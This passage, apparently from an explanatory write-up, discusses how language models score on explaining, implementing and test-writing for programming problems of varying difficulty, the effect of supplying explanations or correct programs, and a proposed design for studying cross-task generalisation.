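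Scores for explaining and writing code both fell as the problems got harder. Explanations scored up to 20 percentage points higher than programs, so the models sometimes described a correct approach but failed to implement it. Test-writing scores instead dipped on problems of medium difficulty and recovered on the hardest ones. The researchers suggest that medium problems have more unusual cases to check, while the hardest ones mainly require a more advanced algorithm.

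These patterns describe how difficulty varies between problems, but they don't establish whether models that are good at writing code are also good at writing tests. Two tasks can be harder on the same problems and still rank models differently. Establishing that the two abilities go together would require many more than four models. The scoring rule also affects difficulty, because exposing every wrong program is harder when contestants made many different mistakes.

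The researchers also gave the models extra information, which provides more direct evidence about what each task requires:

| Information given to the model | Effect on writing code | Effect on writing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Its own explanation | Little change | Not reported |
| The official explanation | Large improvement | Little change |
| A correct program | Not applicable | Large improvement, especially on hard problems |

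A model's own explanation probably adds little because the model already uses the same understanding when it writes the program. The official explanation helps most on hard problems, where finding the approach is the main obstacle. Even with it, the models fail some problems, so implementation is a separate source of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found further evidence of this when Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's programs did about as well with explanations written by a stronger reasoning model as with the official ones.

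Test writing seems to depend more on seeing where an implementation can go wrong than on knowing the general approach. A benchmark of only explanation and code-writing tasks could therefore have one dominant factor that is a poor predictor of test-writing performance.

A study of cross-task generalisation could test what the shared factor is by giving the same models at least three kinds of held-out task, such as repair, translation and test writing, each as both a single prompt and an agent task. If repair and translation scores correlate only when both tasks use the agent scaffold, the shared factor is mostly skill with the scaffold. If they correlate across formats and among models of similar size, the main alternative to an ability to generalise is general coding skill. Separating those two also requires scores on trained tasks in both formats.
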